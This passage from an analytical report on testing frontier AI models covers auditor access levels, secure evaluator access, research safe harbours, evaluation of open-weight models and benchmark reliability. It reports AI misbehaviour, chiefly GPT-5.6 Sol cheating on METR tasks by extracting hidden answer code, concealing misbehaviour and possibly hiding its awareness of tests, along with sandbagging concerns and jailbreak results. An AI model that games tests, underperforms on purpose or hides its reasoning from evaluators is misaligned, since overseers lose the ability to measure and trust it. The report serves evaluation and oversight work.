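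The study did not cover access to weights, training data or documents, so it neither confirms nor undermines the result of the auditing game. It also did not test for dangerous abilities, the main concern of most proposals for frontier models. Its most useful lesson is that there is no general answer to how much access an evaluator needs. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" but does not define "sufficient".

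### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues ask how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving the auditor access to more information than the one below.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its interface, with safety filters on or off; an outline of the safeguards; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Conclusions about that system, which rely heavily on the company's word |
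| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access with all safeguards removed; samples of training and test logs; some training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Conclusions about the company's practices as well, with less reliance on its word |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; authority to examine any area of concern | Detection of subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
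| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Confidence that the company is not hiding anything important |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that an AAL-2 auditor can check the company's claims. The auditor re-runs a sample of the developer's own tests, looks for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. But Brundage and colleagues say that audits at either level may catch honest mistakes but will probably miss fraud.

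A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It called for the leading developers to move to AAL-2 soon, and projected that this would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and trade secret protection. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

The levels are more complete than a scale based only on model access, because they also cover time, documents and people. But they rest on expert judgement and on precedents from fields such as accounting and aviation. Nobody yet knows how many more problems an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit of the same company. The manipulation task modestly supports one assumption behind the levels, that evaluators must look inside the model to catch a dishonest developer. Probes that used only the model's decisions detected no manipulation,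 though one extra number was enough to detect clumsy cheating.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. The most serious risk is theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without the public product's safeguards. Others could also copy a model without stealing it, by training a new one on its answers (distillation). OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface. Training data may contain personal information, and researchers have extracted some of it from models even with only black-box access.

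Hurel and colleagues tried to assess these dangers for closed models, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project. They rated each type of access as a low, medium or high risk for several kinds of harm. They considered permission to change a model's internals the riskiest, since a malicious evaluator could plant hidden behaviour or remove the safeguards for every later user. Read-only access to the internals carried a high risk of theft and accidental leaks. For simple prompting, the only high rating was for getting around the safeguards, which developers often ask evaluators to attempt.

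These ratings are informed opinions about what could happen. Hurel and colleagues illustrate them with real incidents, but none involved an outside evaluator of a closed model. In the nearest case, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Companies disclose few such incidents, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe. Still, the security argument against access is much stronger for weights than for prompts, because an evaluator who sends prompts adds little to the risk that a developer already accepts by selling the same access to customers.

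### Giving access securely

Most of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard practice in computer security. Developers can keep weights inside a secure enclave, hardware that shields data even while a program is using it, and let evaluators work in an environment that prevents them from copying anything out. Evaluators' passwords and keys should expire automatically when the work ends. Developers should check an evaluator's own security before granting access, and contracts should require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

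Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps towards bringing outside evaluators into their companies.

Some of these protections could weaken the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their agreed task requires. That is sensible for a narrow test, but an auditor who finds something odd may need to look beyond that task. For this reason, auditors at AAL-3 have the authority to examine any area of concern, which is hard to combine with need-to-know access.

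Another recommendation is that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions. But if the developer can read the logs, it can read the evaluator's secret questions and might train later models on them. An independent body could hold the logs instead and open them only after a suspected breach.

Most of the gain in lie detection came from activations in one layer near the output, which suggests a compromise for some audits. A developer could supply those activations through its interface while keeping the weights on its own computers. This should be considerably safer, since the high rating for theft applies mainly to evaluators who can copy weights. It would not suit every audit, because on Mistral the deeper layers kept adding to the score, and the manipulation task also needed the layer nearest the input.

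## How can models already released, closed or open, be tested?

Once a model is released, evaluators can test it without the developer's agreement. Anyone with an account can test a closed model, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight one. But the developer of a closed model can change it the day after a test or ban the tester, and other people can modify an open-weight model in ways its developer cannot control.

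### Testing through the public product

Most outside tests of closed models use the same chat window or programming interface that paying customers use. These tests have found many problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that outsiders found after release, including some that exploit languages with little training data. Such tests also cover the product people use, including filters and hidden instructions that a test of the bare model leaves out.

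The drawback is that testers can't see what caused a result. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, from a filter that screened the request, or from the software behind the chat window. If only a filter blocks a dangerous answer, anyone who gets past it can get that answer.

Results from a closed model also become outdated. Suppose a university team finds in March that a chatbot gives bad medical advice in 8% of test conversations. In April the developer updates the model or rewrites its hidden instructions, perhaps without announcing it. The 8% figure now applies to a version nobody can use. If another team gets 3% in May, neither team can tell whether the product improved or one of them made a mistake. Longpre and colleagues therefore list lasting access to an unchanging version among researchers' needs.

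A frozen version of a model lets scientists check each other's work, but a regulator wants to know about the product on sale today, so evaluators have to repeat the test on a schedule and report the date and version each time. Because the developer can read whatever testers type into its product, reused questions may not stay secret for long.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Evaluators can test only for problems they have thought of, whereas millions of users will try things that nobody planned for. The developer of a closed model can watch this happen. As UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, developers who control access can detect and disrupt misuse, and improve safeguards as weaknesses appear. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.)

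Conversations with a chatbot are private, unlike posts on a social network, so outsiders see very little of how people use these models and depend on what developers publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite Anthropic's Economic Index, which shows that people use Claude mostly for software development and technical writing. They suggest that companies hosting models could also regularly publish the number of downloads, queries or users. Such figures help evaluators decide what to test, but they don't show whether anyone was harmed.

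Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, which medicine and aviation already use, to learn about harm. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may report, and who sees the results. NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports on behalf of the regulator, which gives people less reason to keep quiet.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous combination of two medicines. Each user who notices may think it is an isolated error, and a general medical benchmark might contain no question about that pair. Evaluators who saw twenty such reports together would notice the pattern and could then test for it directly. But they could not tell from the reports how common the problem is, since nobody knows how many people received the same advice without noticing.

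A serious incident report is also unlikely to establish the cause. In July 2026, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate cases where AI agents act against people's intentions. The proposal covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

### Bans, lawsuits and the research safe harbour

Researchers who test a public AI product can lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues published the detailed case for a research safe harbour in March 2024, the same month as the open letter that asked for one. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the techniques that safety researchers use. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image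 generator, repeatedly suspended, without warning or justification, an artist who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem".

How much research such rules prevent is harder to establish. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and with other researchers. These researchers described choosing tamer topics and sharing findings only with close contacts. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up the idea of testing, so it may understate the problem. It also consists of people who would benefit from looser rules.

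The proposed safe harbour has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue testers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. In return, testers stay within an agreed scope, avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company is not the sole judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. It also cannot waive criminal law, so some tests would remain risky, especially tests of image generators that may produce illegal pictures.

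The technical half deals with account bans. Either a trusted body, such as a university, approves researchers in advance, or the company restores wrongly suspended accounts through an independently reviewed appeals process.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, and a criminal would fail the conditions. Judging conduct works well for lawsuits, because a company can examine the evidence before deciding whether to sue. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide at once whether to cut off somebody who seems to be extracting dangerous information. Approving researchers in advance avoids that problem, but it favors people backed by an institution and reduces the scale and diversity that make outside testing valuable.

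Companies have been slow to protect outside researchers. OpenAI widened its existing protection to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre's *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

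The most concrete step since then came from HackerOne, which hosts programmes where organisations invite hackers to report flaws. In January 2026 it introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). This covers tests of how AI systems behave, such as attempts to produce unintended outputs or get around safeguards. An older, separate safe harbour covers research on traditional security flaws, and a company may adopt one without the other. According to HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide on its own that a tester acted in bad faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

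The framework is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes. HackerOne enables its older safe harbour for security research by default on new programmes, but each company has to switch on the AI version itself. Adopting the AI version does not change which products a programme covers, so a company could display the badge and still leave out its main model. The guidance deals with legal action rather than account bans, the reprisal that Longpre and colleagues had seen companies use.

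### Getting flaw reports to the right people

A tester who finds a flaw may need to report it to more than the model's developer. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on models from several developers, so telling only one leaves the others exposed. Bommasani and colleagues add that a flaw may also concern companies that have built products on the model, or the suppliers of its training data.

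*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that testers fill in a standard flaw report, which would make it easier for developers to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and offer testers a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects. Bommasani and colleagues think the same system could probably carry adverse event reports too.

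Deciding when to publish a flaw is difficult. A 90-day wait gives one developer time to fix it, but telling ten companies makes a leak more likely. If the flaw affects an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

### What changes when the weights are public

Researchers can test an open-weight model on their own computers without fear of losing an account, which is one reason Meta's Llama models were popular with the testers whom Longpre and colleagues knew. Nobody can alter an evaluator's copy, so another team can repeat the work years later on the same model. One condition in Meta's Llama 2 licence might deter some testers, because it ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

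Repeating a test still takes expensive hardware, and a badly configured copy may perform worse than the original. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers. CAISI first reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check its setup for errors.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot apply filters, monitoring or user bans to copies on other people's machines. According to UK AISI, people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal therefore shows very little about what someone could get the model to do. Evaluators have to estimate what it could do after modification, for instance with further training or better supporting software.

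The released weights stay the same, but other people may later find better ways to train or equip the model, so an evaluation before release is partly a forecast. They also make more modified copies than anyone can test.

Evaluators can use download figures to decide which models deserve attention. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it found that the model had 10% as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point.

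### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate what an attacker could do by modifying it. It trained a version to stop refusing requests and to perform better in biology and hacking, then tested it. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" danger threshold in its safety framework.

METR (2025) reviewed the method beforehand. OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed model. METR could suggest better elicitation or more tests, as long as its suggestions concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask whether it should release the weights, and METR did not assess this.

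METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to check ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that OpenAI had adapted. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested every model again. This mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR also asked OpenAI to separate wrong answers from refusals, and to define how much computing power, data and expertise its imagined attacker had.

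OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. The totals in METR's summary add up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one urgent recommendation, a request for clear criteria for a "High" rating, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so outsiders could check much of the test but not the thresholds the model had to stay below.

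OpenAI's threat model also assumed an attacker with limited resources. It did not include METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then releases the new weights for others to build on. The start-up may not intend any harm, but such a chain of modifications is one of the main ways in which an open-weight release differs from a closed one.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. The account appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after the weights were released.

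### Testing without the developer's help

Evaluators who download a model don't need such an agreement. METR lists 15 evaluations on its website and marks three as "No company involvement". All three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports a test of an open-weight model after its release. Using a copy hosted by another company, METR gave R1 tasks that test whether a model can work by itself. R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview, which put it roughly level with the best models of September 2024. METR found no significant evidence of autonomous ability beyond that of existing models. It published the results in March 2025, when R1's weights were already public, so a worrying result could have warned people but could not have prevented the release.

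CAISI evaluates Chinese models under instructions from the US government's AI Action Plan. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

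The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government was plainly using the results to promote American products. That does not make the measurements wrong, and other researchers can repeat the public benchmarks on the same weights. How much the 94% figure matters depends on who is using the model. Resistance to jailbreaks matters a lot to a business that builds a customer service agent on DeepSeek's model, but much less to a criminal, who can strip out the safeguards.

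CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows why outside tests are useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro scored 46% and 44% on those two, while Opus 4.6 scored 63% and 60%. But V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks.

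This pattern would fit a model that had trained on published questions, but also one that is good at mathematics and weaker at abstract puzzles and long programming tasks. CAISI's results do not show which explanation is right. Either way, the benchmarks DeepSeek selected gave too favorable a picture of its model.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from exam statistics and treated models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

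p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting five subject areas equally. It puts ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

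### How far open models lag behind

Evaluators usually express the gap in months. They find a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and count the time between the two releases. The result depends on the test, as the estimates below show.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
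| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI published its estimates for the two named models in July 2026. The 70 short tasks ranged from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those for experts with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The simulated attack had 32 steps on a network of about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model tried it ten times.

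UK AISI's headline estimate that open models lag by four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, not because it cannot hack. The estimates probably understate what open models can do, since UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them.

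Differences in cost, which the table leaves out, narrow the gap. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker who could afford one attempt with Opus could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although the extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it open-weight by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In tests on 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 on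 average.

The evaluators tested the American closed models with safeguards off to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap between K3 and the best closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

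UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read the result as a shrinking gap between a "controllable frontier" and a "lawless openly diffused frontier". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with open ones, so he has an interest in describing it this way.

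The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, and a shorter lag does not always mean more danger. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. If open models made a similar jump after the usual delay, attackers would have access to much greater ability. UK AISI warned that its results do not predict whether this will happen, and its figures cover only hacking, not other dangers such as help with biological weapons.

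### Should open developers have the same testing duties?

People who want lighter duties for open developers point to the benefits of openness. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on a version that nobody will change or withdraw. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some of UK AISI's safety work requires. Open developers have also been more transparent on average, according to the index that Bommasani and colleagues cite. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk.

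The work by METR, CAISI and UK AISI partly supports the argument that outsiders will test open models anyway, but outsiders usually get the weights only when everyone else does. If they find a dangerous ability, they can tell defenders, and the developer can hold back its next model, but no one can undo the release. Voluntary testing after release is therefore a poor substitute for testing before it, at least for models near the frontier.

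Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much danger a release adds. Closed models come with safeguards, monitoring and the threat of a ban, so defenders of a release cannot show that it gives attackers little new just by pointing out that the model trails the best closed ones by months. A fairer comparison is with the best open model already available. By that standard, GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 each gave attackers something new, while a small model well behind them would add almost nothing.

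This suggests that a model's ability should determine how much testing its developer should do, whether the model is open or closed. A university that releases a small translation model should not have to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's, which takes considerable computing power and expertise. But a developer about to release the world's most capable open model has a stronger reason to run such a test than the developer of a closed model does, because it cannot correct a mistake after release.

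After release, an open developer cannot monitor copies on private computers, so requiring this would effectively ban open release. Bommasani and colleagues look instead to the companies that distribute and host models, which can at least count downloads and users. It is less clear who should test a modified version. Someone who makes a model dangerous through further training may have far fewer resources than the original developer and may not know that the new version needs testing.

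## How far can the results be trusted?

If regulation bases a developer's duties on its model's measured ability, the measurement needs to be roughly right. A score can be too low if the evaluators fail to get the model's best performance or if the model deliberately underperforms. It can be too high if the model has already seen the answers or finds a way to cheat. Several of these errors can affect the same score, and they may partly cancel out without anyone noticing.

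### Weak elicitation and too little time

Getting a fair result from a model takes a lot of preparation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. METR's staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model on a larger set, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 attempts in all.

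The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, although in theory those attempts take about a day. The software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review any attempt that looks like cheating. Staff also check that the model had enough tokens to finish its work.

Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Evaluators often get less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, but it got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release,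 and he expects this to get worse.

A short test may reveal a dangerous ability, but finding none is poor evidence that the model lacks one. Short deadlines therefore most weaken findings that a model has no dangerous abilities, which are the results a developer would most like to announce.

Testers need enough access as well as enough time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers versions of GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and check it for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI adds that few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat the worst-case retraining it did on gpt-oss. Outsiders therefore still depend largely on developers to test the worst case.

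### Wrong and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each task is based on a real bug in an open-source project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove errors from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

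Many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

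By these figures, about 82 of the 500 tasks were close to unsolvable. A model that solved all the others would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. On that evidence alone, the leading models had nearly mastered the benchmark, and flaws in the benchmark accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

But the models' training data also contained some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later release of the software, in which the developers had added the feature that the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to draw answers from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number.

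Broken tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified and leaked answers raised them, and nobody can tell how much each affected a particular model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

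The best model scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests probably explain part of this, since the engineers found that some tests accepted incomplete repairs. Copying may explain more of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

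The first audit probably missed tests that accept wrong answers, because it covered only tasks that a model had often failed. Reviewing failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but a wrong answer that passes isn't recorded as a failure.

Mathematics benchmarks are no more reliable, even though their answers are easier to check. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

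Evaluators that keep checking their own tests find errors in them, so an evaluator that has never announced a correction may not have checked. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it also changed or removed some existing ones. METR (2026) explains that these generally had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published measurements.

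### Evaluation awareness

A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards, or may hide an ability. Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test because it writes in its reasoning that the task looks like one. But a model may also recognise a test without writing so.

Apollo Research, a safety group that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the new model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them and no longer write this down. OpenAI acknowledged the second possibility in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In separate tests of the same model, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about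 the test environment. This makes the first explanation less plausible, though the two groups ran different tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

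METR relies on evidence from outside the test to answer the fair objection that no result could then count as good news. For instance, it gives OpenAI credit for extensively monitoring the model's internal use and for not training the model against its written reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to leave out its intentions. A clean test result is more believable if the evaluator can confirm such things, but doing so takes deep access to the developer's systems and goes well beyond a conventional pre-release test.

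Another partial remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model answer instead. On coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something in about 0.25% of cases that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, a good deal more often than GPT-5.5 did. An outside evaluator would struggle to repeat this test, because only the developer has the conversations.

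Some people at AI companies are pessimistic. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

### Cheating and the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends, as models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

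To calculate it, METR fits a curve much like CAISI's to the results, with the time a task takes people in place of its difficulty. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For a strong model, h depends most on the long tasks, and METR had only 31 that it expected to take people eight hours or more.

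METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer.

Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 20-hour task. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. The success rate is 33% if METR counts cheating as failure, 67% if it counts cheating as success, and 50% if it throws out those attempts. If the model cheats all six times, throwing out those attempts leaves no data for the task. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the most informative long tasks.

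Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a 50% time horizon of 48 hours or more. This example uses real measurements from METR.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under the 48-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Exempt |
| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Covered |
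| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Covered |

The same model, with the same attempts at the same tasks, is exempt or covered depending on the scoring convention. The confidence interval in the first row doesn't account for uncertainty about which convention is right. Because the whole interval lies below 48 hours, a regulator might take it as strong evidence that the law does not apply, even though a different convention would give 71 hours.

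The classification also depends on how the law is worded. If the law required the lower end of the interval to exceed 48 hours, the second row would change to exempt, because its interval starts at 13 hours.

None of the three conventions is obviously correct. Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives 270 hours, which is probably much too high because finding the answer is not the same as doing the work. If a law is meant to address models that get around restrictions, then skill at getting around a test's restrictions is relevant evidence, and evaluators would do better to report it separately than to include it in the hours estimate.

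A law that used such a measure would at least need to fix the convention in advance, so that developers could not choose the one that exempts them. It would also need to fix the instructions and the scaffold, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. This would make the legal outcome predictable but not necessarily right, and the harm from wrongly exempting a model would depend on which duties it was exempted from.

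Even with a fixed convention, a 48-hour reading would be unreliable, because METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also said that none of the three estimates was a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was probably a sensible judgement, but some of the evidence came from the company being evaluated.

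The human times are also somewhat uncertain. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model whose true horizon was exactly on the 48-hour line could then be measured at anywhere from about 21 to 110 hours. The author is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all the code, but others can check it because it is public. In January, one of the measure's main authors had already complained, in a note published by METR (2026), that many people overstate its precision.

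The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Legislators who chose a threshold by counting doublings would be assuming that each doubling is an equal increase in difficulty.

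### From the test to real use

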